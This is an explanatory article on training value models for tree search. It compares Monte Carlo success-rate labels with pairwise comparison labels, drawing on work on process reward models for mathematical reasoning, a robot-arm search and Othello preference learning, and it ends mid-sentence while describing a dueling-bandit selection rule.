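# Training value estimators for tree search from pairwise comparisons of rollouts

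## Tree search, value estimates and two kinds of training label

Tree search is a family of methods for solving problems that take many steps. A program starts from the original problem, tries several possible next steps and several continuations of each, and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. Chess and Go programs choose their moves this way. More recently, researchers have applied tree search to language models, which can write a mathematical solution or formal proof one step at a time and return to an earlier point when a line of reasoning fails.

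This kind of tree search depends on an estimate of how promising each unfinished solution is. Engineers usually train a neural network to make the estimate, using one of two kinds of label. The first is a number for each partial solution, most often the share of sampled continuations that succeeded, which the network learns to predict. The second is a comparison that marks one of two partial solutions as better, from which the network learns only to score that one higher. A comparison carries less information than two numbers, but it is often easier to obtain, and the search mostly uses the estimates to choose between branches. The question is when training on comparisons gives a better search than training on numbers.

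### Nodes, steps and rollouts

In a game, each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a legal move. In language-model reasoning, a node is usually the problem together with the reasoning written so far, and a branch adds one more step. The policy is the model that proposes the next move or step, and sibling steps are the alternatives it proposes from the same partial solution. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) also describes trees in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is an attempt to rewrite it. Small steps allow more precise guidance, but they make the tree larger and the search needs more computation.

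*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the labelling of solutions with a school algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. Suppose a partial solution has reached the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and the policy proposes two sibling steps. Step A cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7). Step B begins trying whole numbers for x, one after another. Both steps are legitimate and can lead to the answer, 14.

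Now suppose the policy finishes the solution eight times from each step. Six of the eight continuations from A reach 14, and three of the eight from B do. Each continuation is a rollout, which the policy samples to the end so that a program can check the result. The averages, 0.75 and 0.375, are Monte Carlo estimates of the two steps' Q-values. A step's Q-value is the expected success after taking that step in that state, and it depends on the policy that continues from there. A policy that never lost its place while trying numbers would succeed from B every time, so B's Q-value would be 1.

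### Monte Carlo tree search

Programmers used rollouts to judge positions well before they combined them with a tree. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020) traces the idea to Abramson's 1990 work on Othello and a 1993 Go program by the physicist Brügmann. Brügmann's program played random moves to the end of the game many times and averaged the results for each candidate move. It played better than chance but worse than programs built on hand-written Go knowledge. The breakthrough came in 2006 with Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, which described how to grow the tree one simulation at a time, using the results of earlier simulations to guide later ones. His program, Crazy Stone, won a computer Go tournament on the small 9×9 board.

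The method repeats a loop of four phases for as long as the search budget lasts:

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and follows branches downward, applying a fixed rule at each node, until it reaches a node that still has untried continuations.
2. Expansion. It adds one of those continuations to the tree (some versions add all of them).
3. Rollout. It plays on from the new node to an end and checks the result. The early Go programs played random moves here; a language-model system samples from its policy.
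4. Backup. It returns to the root along the same path and updates two counts at every node on the way. The number of visits always rises by one, and the number of successes rises by one if the rollout succeeded.

A typical search in a game runs 1,000 to 10,000 of these iterations, according to Plaat. Wei and colleagues give a usual range of 16 to 128 rollouts for mathematics with language models, where every step requires running a large network. With so few rollouts, the search relies more on each estimate.

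The selection rule decides where the effort goes. The best-known one is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. They treated every node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to pay better. In the form that Plaat gives, the program computes for each child of the current node

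UCT = w/n + C · √(ln N / n)

and moves to the child with the highest result. Here w is the number of successes among the simulations that passed through the child, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and C is a constant, zero or larger, that the designer chooses. The first term is the child's success rate so far. The second is a bonus for children with few visits.

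In the algebra example, the parent has 16 visits and each sibling has 8. With C = 1, the bonus for both is √(ln 16 / 8), or about 0.59. Step A scores 1.34 and step B 0.96, so the search picks A. Each further visit to A shrinks A's bonus, while B's bonus grows slowly with the logarithm of N. If A keeps succeeding three times in four, the search returns to B after 31 more visits to A. With C = 0.1, another common setting, it would return only after more than 10⁴⁸ visits, so in practice it never would. Because the formula adds a success rate to a bonus, it works as intended only if the two are on comparable scales. Raw win counts meet this condition, but a learned score may not.

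Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of limited length with rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of choosing a wrong first step tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. This guarantee is asymptotic, and a search of 100 rollouts is far from the limit. Their bonus has an additional factor of 2, so values of C from different papers are not directly comparable. When the budget runs out, the program usually takes the most visited step at the root rather than the one with the highest average, which may lead only because of two or three lucky rollouts.

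### What a value model replaces

Rollouts take a lot of computation because each one carries a solution all the way to its end, and the program then keeps only the result. A value model, which is a trained network that gives a partial solution a single score, replaces the rollouts in the third phase. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Functions in Higher-Order Logic* (2019) describes a deep neural network that directly returns the value, which was previously the proportion of random walks that reached a winning state. The two methods can also be combined, as in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes stopping each simulation at a certain depth and using the value function to estimate the rest.

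The other three phases can stay the same. If the search expands a new node below step A and the value model scores it 0.7, backup includes that score in A's running average as if it were a rollout result. If A averaged 0.75 over eight visits, its average over nine is (8 × 0.75 + 0.7)/9, or about 0.744.

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaZero, which defeated the strongest existing programs in chess, shogi and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its network estimates the game's result as a value v, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Training moves v towards the results of games that the program plays against itself. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for its opponent, Stockfish, and lost none of 100 games. A good value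 estimate can evidently make up for searching far fewer positions, although AlphaZero's success also depended on the moves its network proposed, which narrowed the search.

Simpler searches also use value models. *TreeThink* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026), a software library for proof search, provides two such searches. Best-first search always expands the unexpanded node with the highest score in the tree. Beam search works level by level and keeps only the k highest-scoring nodes at each depth. Both depend only on the order of the scores, while UCT also depends on their size.

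Their experiments suggest that no single search rule is best everywhere. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, one language model solved 49.4% of the problems in the proof language Lean with a single attempt, 54.9% with best-first search and 57.4% with a version of Monte Carlo tree search that scores nodes directly and runs no rollouts. With another model and another proof language, Isabelle, the figures were 42.2%, 65.1% and 61.8%. The searches used far more computation than a single attempt, since they could expand up to 512 nodes per problem. The node score in these runs was a crude one, based on the probability the language model assigned to its own steps, adjusted for length, with no training on success or failure.

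### Process scores, outcome scores and best-of-n

In language model research, a trained scorer is called an outcome reward model if it scores only the finished answer, and a process reward model if it scores each intermediate step. A process reward model can therefore guide a search before there is a finished answer.

Much of the work on both began without a tree. In best-of-n, the policy samples n complete solutions, a model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each as right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier on these labels. At test time the verifier again chose among 100 solutions. They found that a verifier trained to make a prediction after every token (a word or a piece of one) eventually outperformed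 one that judged only the complete text. The token-level verifier was in effect a value function, though all its labels came from final answers. Performance improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. They suspected that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scored highly. Tree search carries a similar risk, since it also looks for whatever the model scores highest.

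Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions. They scored each whole solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. Best-of-n selection with this score solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set when many solutions were sampled, and the process model outperformed an outcome model at every value of n. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using a large process model to supply the labels, and process labels again gave better results. Best-of-n is still an indirect test of a search guide, because it shows whether a model can rank finished solutions to a problem, while a tree search needs to rank unfinished ones.

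The term "process reward model" also has two meanings, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. Some researchers use the score to mean the probability that a step is correct, while others use it to mean the probability that the partial solution will end in a correct answer, which is the definition in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The two scores differ for Step B in the algebra example. Trying whole numbers is valid, so a perfect judge of correctness would score it near 1, but the policy reaches a correct answer from there only about three times in eight. Lightman and colleagues allowed their human labellers a third verdict, "neutral", partly to cover valid but poor suggestions like this one. A search with a limited budget needs the second kind of score, because it has to decide where the next simulation is most likely to reach a correct answer.

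### Three training losses

A loss measures how far a model's output is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce that loss. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the three losses relevant here. In each, f is the raw score the network gives a partial solution, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

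Pointwise training takes one partial solution at a time. The network's prediction is r = σ(f) and the label is y. The mean squared error is the average over the training set of

(r − y)²

and the binary cross-entropy is the average of

−[y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)].

The label y may be 0, 1 or a fraction such as 0.75. Both losses are smallest when the prediction equals the label. *FreePRM* (2025) says that most process reward models use cross-entropy and gives OVM as an example of training with squared error. AlphaZero's value estimator was also trained with squared error, but on a scale from −1 to 1.

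Pairwise training takes a preference pair, in which the label marks partial solution u as better than v. The model's probability that u beats v is σ(f(u) − f(v)), and the loss is the average of

−ln σ(f(u) − f(v)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, based on the model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It depends only on the difference between the two scores.

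Suppose a network gives step A a score of 1.1 and step B a score of 0.2. For pointwise training the labels are 0.75 and 0.375. The logistic function turns the scores into predictions of 0.75 and 0.55, so the network is right about A and too optimistic about B. The pairwise label records only that A is better. The difference in scores is 0.9, σ(0.9) is about 0.71, and the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. Adding 5 to both scores has very different effects on the three losses:

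| Loss | Scores 1.1 and 0.2 | Scores 6.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.643 | 2.391 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.341 | 0.341 |

After the shift, the network predicts that either step will almost always lead to success. Both pointwise losses penalise this heavily, but the Bradley-Terry loss is unchanged. A model trained only on pairs can therefore rank A above B without giving a usable estimate of how often either succeeds.

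The pointwise loss on these two steps is lowest when their scores are about 1.10 and −0.51, which correspond to 0.75 and 0.375 and lie 1.61 apart. The Bradley-Terry loss on this one pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, from 0.69 when they are equal to 0.34 at a gap of 0.9 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it never reaches a minimum. The comparison label would be the same if the steps had 8 and 0 successes, or 4 and 3, so it doesn't indicate how wide the gap should be. Something else has to limit the gap, such as other pairs that push the scores in the opposite direction.

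### Where a pairwise label comes from

The most direct source of comparisons is a difference in Q-values. A researcher estimates the success rate of each sibling step from rollouts, as in the example, and marks the higher one as better. This saves no rollouts, since the comparison needs both estimates, but it may remove some of their noise. Eight rollouts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they may be enough to show which of two steps is better when their success rates are far apart.

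A second source of pairwise labels is the outcomes of individual rollouts, which need no averaging. One rollout from A is paired with one from B, and the pair is kept only if one succeeded and the other failed. If the true success rates are 0.75 and 0.375, A wins with probability 0.75 × 0.625, about 0.47, and B wins with probability 0.25 × 0.375, about 0.09. The other 44% of pairs are ties and are dropped, so A wins five out of six of the pairs that remain. Over many such pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is ln 5, or 1.61. Pointwise training produces the same gap, because the odds that A wins a kept pair always equal A's odds of success divided by B's. Many crude comparisons can therefore recover how far apart two steps are, but not the common level of their scores. Labels made from averaged Q-values lose this property if every copy of the pair has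 the same winner.

When few rollouts reach an end, they can be compared by their estimated distance to the goal instead of by their results. In *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) did this for the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid. They cut rollouts off after a fixed number of moves, estimated how many moves each final arrangement was from the solution, and preferred the rollout that had come closer. Equal estimates counted as a tie. They used these preferences directly in the search and did not train a model on them. With the best settings for each method, the search solved the puzzle about as often as one that used the numerical estimates. Labels made this way are wrong whenever an error in the distance estimate changes the order of two states.

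A language model can also act as the judge, either by comparing steps or by giving them numerical scores. Akbudak and colleagues' library includes an evaluator that compares candidate proof steps in pairs in a knockout tournament and scores each step by the round it reaches. They use these comparisons during the search, but the comparisons could also serve as training labels. Another judge in the library scores each step on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 20.

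The last source is a person. Joppen and colleagues argue that people are better at choosing between two options than at giving exact values on a numerical scale, and the wider practice of training models on human comparisons of behaviour rests on the same reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues mention an early example with language models, which ranked candidate passages for a collaborative story by human workers' preferences. The argument is weaker for steps in a proof or a calculation. A mathematician comparing steps A and B would very likely choose A, because cross-multiplying is the tidier method. But this judgement about the mathematics need not match the success rate of a particular policy, which might be poor at algebra and quite reliable at trying numbers one after another.

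## Labels from Monte Carlo estimates of the final outcome

A common way to train a process reward model without human labellers is to fit it to Monte Carlo estimates of each step's success rate. The method needs only problems with checkable answers. Its statistical advantage is that the share of successful rollouts from a step is an unbiased estimate of the policy's success rate from that step. A single label may be far off, but the errors of many labels tend to cancel, and with enough data both pointwise losses push the network towards the true rate. The resulting score is on the scale that UCT uses, and the search can use it to compare partial solutions in distant branches as well as siblings.

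### Labelling a step by completing it

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search. They split each solution into steps and labelled every step as follows:

1. They gave a language model, which they call the completer, the problem and the solution up to and including the step.
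2. The completer finished the solution N times.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known one.
4. The program turned the N results into a label. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeeded.

In the algebra example, steps A and B have soft labels of 0.75 and 0.375, but both get a hard label of 1. Hard labels separate two siblings only when one has no successes, which is rare for any reasonable step. If the policy succeeds from a step 40% of the time, eight rollouts give that step a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%.

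With N = 8, Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to school word problems from GSM8K and 270,000 to harder competition problems from MATH. They trained on the hard labels for convenience, since a language model can learn to output one of two tokens without changes to its design. They then tested the model using best-of-n with 256 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. On 500 MATH problems, with solutions from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, this method's accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, the accuracies were 93.2%, 91.8% and 88.0%, respectively.

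The researchers also checked 160 steps by hand. With their largest completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, which the researchers attributed to false positives. For example, if a step contains an error but the completer still reaches the right answer 5% of the time, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is 19% with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human judgements with more rollouts. Even so, verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) presents them as the two common strategies.

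### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step takes a lot of computation. A 16-step solution needs 128 rollouts at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that needs less computation. It relies on a suggestion by Lightman and colleagues that labels up to the first wrong step are enough to train a process reward model.

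The method starts from a solution with a wrong answer and samples rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the search for the error continues in the second half, on the assumption that the first half is sound. Otherwise, it continues in the first half. The method repeats this on the remaining part until one step is left. In an example from the paper, checks after steps 4, 6 and 7 give success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so step 7 is the first error. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Luo and colleagues aimed to divide each solution into about 16 pieces, which requires four checks and 32 rollouts.

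They also kept the rollouts, in a tree whose nodes are partial solutions, so that each stored rollout could become the starting point of another binary search. The program chooses the next one by adding a bonus for rarely visited nodes to the priority

0.5^(1 − MC) · 0.9^(length/500)

where MC is the success rate at the node where the rollout began and length is the number of tokens in the rollout. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens has a priority of 0.84 if it began at a node with a success rate of 0.9, and 0.48 if the rate was 0.1. The first kind is more useful for training, because it contains a mistake that the policy usually avoids. This tree serves only to collect data. It resembles Monte Carlo tree search, but it doesn't look for the solution to a new problem.

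Luo and colleagues started with the 12,000 problems in the MATH training set, ran 32 rollouts on each, and dropped those that the policy always or never solved. With the same computing budget, labelling step by step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, or 75 times as many. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. The paper reports only this relative efficiency, not the money or computing time used, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the binary search and how much from reusing rollouts.

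Using the resulting model's scores to weight a vote over 64 solutions raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. An unweighted vote reached 67.2%, so most of this gain came from voting. Weighting by a model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels gave 67.6%.

### A direct comparison of soft, hard and pairwise labels

Many nodes in the OmegaPRM tree have several next steps, so the data can also supply preference pairs. Luo and colleagues trained process reward models in three ways and measured how accurately each classified steps as correct or incorrect.

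| Training label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, soft | 70.1% |
| Pointwise, hard | 63.3% |
| Pairwise | 64.2% |

This is important evidence against pairwise training, because the soft labels won by 5.9 points with the source of the data held fixed. It is less clear how far the result carries over to tree search, because the models were tested on classifying steps, not ranking them. Classifying steps requires a threshold that works for every problem. Training on pairs of siblings doesn't produce one, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the siblings' scores. A model trained this way could classify steps badly and still choose perfectly between siblings. Luo and colleagues did not measure how well the models ranked siblings or run a search with them. They call the test set small but don't give its size or the source of its labels.

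The way they made the pairs may have cost some accuracy too. For two steps with estimated success rates p and q, they set the probability that the first is better to

½(1 + p − q)

which is the chance that one rollout from the first step beats one from the second, with ties split evenly. For steps A and B this gives 0.6875, and the Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the scores are 0.79 apart. Dropping the ties would give a gap of 1.61, the same as pointwise training. Splitting them therefore halves the difference that the model learns. The formula applies only when both steps have at least one success. The paper calls the other case straightforward, which presumably means that a step with any success simply beats a step with none. One success against none would then count as a certain win, while eight against one would count as a win with probability 0.94.

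### How much noise eight rollouts leave

The standard error of a success rate p estimated from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a step with a true rate of 0.5 and eight rollouts, it is about 0.18. The step's soft label equals the true rate in 27% of cases, is off by 0.125 in 44%, and is off by at least 0.25 in the remaining 29%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

The order of two siblings can be much more reliable than either value. The binomial distribution gives the following chances when each sibling has eight independent rollouts:

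| True success rates | Right order | Tie | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 48.2% | 19.3% | 32.5% |

If four of eight rollouts succeed from the sibling with a success rate of 0.70 and one of eight from the sibling with a rate of 0.40, the soft labels are 0.5 and 0.125. Both are far too low, but their order is right. For these two siblings, both estimates miss by 0.1 or more about 32% of the time, and the order is still right in 74% of those cases. Across all pairs of estimates, 93% of those that aren't tied rank the two steps correctly.

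The estimates order the closer siblings correctly less than half the time, and 40% of the labels are wrong after ties are dropped. The gap between the true rates is 0.05, while the standard error of the difference between two eight-rollout estimates is 0.25. Making the gap twice the standard error would take about 800 rollouts per step, compared with 20 for siblings with true rates of 0.70 and 0.40.

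A designer can avoid the least reliable labels by pairing only steps whose estimates lie far apart, as the mathematics system rStar-Math does with its highest- and lowest-valued steps. A search also loses little when it confuses two steps that are almost equally good. These figures describe single labels, but a network trained on soft labels averages over many of them and may recover an order that no individual pair of estimates shows reliably.

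### Bias from the completer

More rollouts reduce the noise in a Monte Carlo label but don't remove its bias, because the label measures the success of one particular completer. *SCAN* (2025) traces much of the error in such labels to the completer's limitations. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels, and that a completer not trained on the questions it was labelling produced much worse ones.

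This dependence is useful when the search continues with the same policy, because the value estimates should then reflect how often that policy succeeds, given its weaknesses. It causes problems when the policy changes after labelling. Comparing steps in pairs partly protects against this. If the completer is weaker in every respect, the success rates of steps A and B both fall, and their order may stay the same. But if it is poor at algebra and still tries whole numbers carefully, only A's rate falls, and the label can reverse.

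In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) found that a verifier trained on one model's rollouts can still be useful for another model. They trained a verifier entirely on rollouts from the smaller of two versions of Google's PaLM 2. When they used it to select among the larger version's solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.7% to 92.6%, compared with 89.4% for a majority vote.

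They also describe how the two kinds of label err in opposite directions. Soft labels are too low for sound steps because the completer sometimes fails after them, while hard labels are too high for flawed steps because one lucky completion is enough to mark a step as correct. In a test with three small models on GSM8K, soft labels gave better results by 2.2 to 4.5 points when solutions were selected by their highest step score, but hard labels were better by 0.7 to 1.4 points when the lowest score was used. Which labels worked better thus depended on how the scores were used for selection, which is another reason for caution about the classification test by Luo and colleagues.

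In most of Zihan Wang and colleagues' experiments, including the scores of the first steps made best-of-n selection worse, probably because it is hard to predict the outcome of a solution that has barely begun. Best-of-n can ignore those scores, but a tree search has to choose between early steps before it can reach later ones.

### Lucky completions and the "Lessons" study

A completer can also reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by guessing or by making a second mistake that cancels the first. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct answers and found that flawed reasoning became more common as the problems got harder. According to a summary on Hugging Face, over 50% of such solutions had flawed reasoning when the problems were as hard as those in Omni-MATH, an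 olympiad-level collection.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba first tried to build a process reward model from large-scale Monte Carlo labels. The results disappointed them, so they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and used two tests. One was best-of-n with eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems. The other was *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. Its score, F1, is high only if a model finds the errors and accepts the correct solutions.

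| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the same solutions were labeled. The judge's labels were clearly better than the Monte Carlo labels for finding errors and slightly worse for choosing a final answer. The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data, though its labels were for different solutions. None of the four models chose answers better than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

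The researchers then kept only solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. This filter removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest was as good at finding errors as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter for their final 7-billion-parameter model, which reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%. In a separate experiment with three million samples, hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels performed substantially better after it. Requiring more than one success out of eight for a positive label made the results worse.

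These findings are strong evidence against using Monte Carlo labels to measure whether a step is correct, but much weaker evidence against using them to guide search, which needs the policy's chance of success. A step with a small error that the policy usually fixes should score low for correctness but high as a place to continue. The distinction matters less when users need a valid argument as well as a right answer, because a rollout that reaches the right answer by luck shouldn't count as a success.

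They also ran a simple search, in which the policy proposed eight candidates for each step and the program kept the highest-scoring one. With their 72-billion-parameter process model, whose training labels had passed the same filter, the search solved 66.6% of the problems, compared with 66.5% for best-of-8 with an outcome reward model of the same size. They suggest that judging only the current step may lead the search to choose steps that look good only locally, and that value models are better suited to search. They did not test this by running the search with one of their models trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels.

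### Labels that measure progress

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps pointwise training but builds a comparison into the label. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step 1 if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the algebra example, 9 of the 16 rollouts from the two siblings succeeded, so 0.56 is a reasonable estimate of the rate before either step. The ratio is 1.33 for step A and 0.67 for step B, so A is labeled 1 and B is labeled 0, although both would get a hard label of 1.

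One project runs more rollouts per step than earlier projects, with the most where the policy rarely succeeds: 128 if it solves the problem less than 10% of the time, 32 if it solves it at least 90% of the time, and 64 in between. A language model then judges the same steps, and the project drops any solution where the two sets of labels disagree. About half of the solutions remain, which gives 23,000 training examples. The trained model checks each step by writing out an analysis and running a short program before it gives a verdict.

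On ProcessBench, the ratio labels gave an F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. Requiring a ratio of at least 1, so that a step must not lower the estimated success rate at all, reduced the F1 to 72.3. Noise is a likely reason. If a step leaves a true success rate of 0.5 unchanged and each estimate uses 64 rollouts, the ratio falls below 1 nearly half the time by chance, but below 0.8 only about one time in ten. The two-point gain over hard labels is modest, and the test again measured error-finding and involved no search.

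### A value head in a robot search

*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on Monte Carlo results in a tree search for a simulated robot arm. Its policy, Octo, is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. An earlier system, VLAPS, used such a policy in a Monte Carlo tree search without a value model. *V-VLAPS* adds a value head, a small network that takes Octo's internal representation of a state as input and predicts how well the attempt will end.

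The training data were recordings of Octo acting without search. Each state in a successful attempt got the label 0.99^d, where d is the number of decisions left until the end, and each state in a failed attempt got 0. The head learned to predict these labels by minimizing mean squared error. Each label comes from a single rollout, the noisiest possible Monte Carlo estimate, so the head has to average over similar states. Low values dominated the data, so the researchers discarded many low-value examples for four of the five groups of tasks. This kept the head from predicting zero everywhere, but it also made its output a biased estimate of Octo's average result.

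The search was tested on 100 attempts in each group. With a limit of 600 seconds per attempt, success averaged 87.4% both with and without the value head. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, it averaged 91.6% with the head and 88.4% without. If the 500 attempts per method are treated as independent, this 3.2-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which suggests that the head helps but is not conclusive. Octo alone succeeded in 60.2% of attempts.

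The failures help explain why the head made no difference at the shorter limit. On the three hardest tasks in one group, 13 of the 15 failed attempts used all 600 seconds before the robot made its first move. In those searches, the head gave the candidate movements values between −0.01 and 0.02. Success was still so far away that almost every option looked equally poor, and such small differences hardly affect a selection rule that adds a much larger exploration bonus to each value.

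## Ranking positions and states in games and classical planning

Researchers trained programs to rank game positions and planning states well before they applied the idea to language-model reasoning. Games and planning puzzles are convenient because their rules are exact and a program can easily play thousands of games or attempt hundreds of problems. When nobody has estimated a Q-value, the comparisons can come from experts' recorded choices, pairs of rollouts, or solutions that another program has already found.

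### Expert moves as comparisons in Othello

Runarsson and Lucas (2014), in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, trained value models on 1,000 games from the French Othello League and tested them on another 1,000. Their program chooses a move by scoring the position that each legal move leads to and playing the move with the best score. For training, the expert's move comes from the game record, and the rules of the game determine the alternatives. If a player with seven legal moves takes a corner, that turn gives six preference pairs, each preferring the position after the corner move to the position after one of the other moves. The 1,000 training games produced over 400,000 training examples without any rollouts.

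The value model is linear. It describes a position by a list of features x and scores it as w·x, the weighted sum of those features. The richer of the two feature sets used 15 small patterns of squares and had 6,561 weights. For a chosen position c and a rejected position r from the same turn, training looks for weights that satisfy

w·(x_c − x_r) ≥ 1

The 1 is an arbitrary safety margin. Experts choose differently in the same position, so no set of weights can satisfy every condition. The fitting method, a support vector machine, therefore penalises violations while keeping the weights small. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so any feature that both positions share cancels out. Widening the gap beyond the margin lowers the Bradley-Terry loss but not this one.

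The main alternative was temporal-difference learning, a form of pointwise training. It predicts the final result of the game, with 1 for a black win, −1 for a white win and 0 for a draw. It moves the value of each position towards the value of the next one, instead of fitting every position directly to the result, so information about the result spreads backwards through the game. Runarsson and Lucas used a least-squares version that solves for the weights directly and needs no step size.

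With the richer features, the best preference-trained model picked the expert's move 53% of the time on the test games, far more often than the temporal-difference model. The researchers then held a league of 17 players, each looking only one move ahead. Each pair played 2,000 games, two from each of 1,000 opening positions, swapping colours between them. The preference-trained player won its match against every opponent. It took about 57% of the points (1,134.5 to 865.5) against its strongest rival, which other researchers had trained with a mixture of simulated evolution and temporal-difference learning.

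However, that rival did better against weak opponents. Runarsson and Lucas suggest this is because their player had learned only from games between strong players and had seen few of the positions that poor play produces. This weakness matters for tree search, which also explores bad moves and needs sensible scores for the positions they lead to. In *On imitating Connect-4 game trajectories using an approximate n-tuple evaluation function*, Runarsson and Lucas (2015) raise the related concern that a program playing by its own learned function reaches different positions from those in its training games and may play worse as a result.

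The comparison method learned from the moves experts preferred, while temporal-difference learning used game results, so the contest between them doesn't isolate the effect of comparing. A third method in the study is a better control. It used the same expert choices, features and fitting software as the comparison method, but learned to classify each position separately as chosen or rejected. It predicted expert moves much less accurately and produced a weaker player. This is probably because the classifier needs a single threshold for all positions, so it has to score the position after the best move in a lost game above a good position that an expert rejected in another game. The need for a single threshold also complicated Luo and colleagues' test on reasoning steps.

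The form of the pairwise loss also mattered. Runarsson and Lucas fitted a Bradley-Terry model that treats the features of a position as a team, a leading method for predicting moves in Go. It was slightly better than the margin method with a simple set of 192 features, but much worse with the 6,561 features. They attribute this mostly to the fact that the model requires binary features, which meant discarding how often a pattern occurred.

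With the simple features, both kinds of training learned that corners are valuable, but only preference learning reliably learned that the squares next to an empty corner are dangerous. Temporal-difference learning did slightly better in the last stage of the game, when the result is only a few moves away and the squares beside a corner have often already changed colour.

Every player looked one move ahead, so the league tested only how well the models ranked sibling positions. A deeper search would also compare positions from different branches, and the training pairs contained no such comparisons.

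### Comparing rollouts inside the search

An ordinary iteration of Monte Carlo tree search ends in one rollout, which leaves nothing to compare. The preference-based search of Joppen and colleagues, which has no value model, therefore picks two moves at every node it visits:

1. At the root, the selection rule picks two moves. At each of the two nodes they lead to, it again picks two, and so on down the tree.
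2. Wherever a move leads to a state that is not yet in the tree, the program adds the state and runs a rollout from it.
3. On the way back up, each node compares the results of its two moves and records a win for the better one, or half a win each for a tie.
4. The node passes only the better result to its parent, so every node records at most one comparison per iteration.

The selection rule comes from the dueling-bandit problem. In this variant of the slot-machine problem behind UCT, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which of them did better. For each pair of moves i and j, the node stores w(i,j), the number of times i has beaten j, and computes an optimistic estimate of how often i wins:

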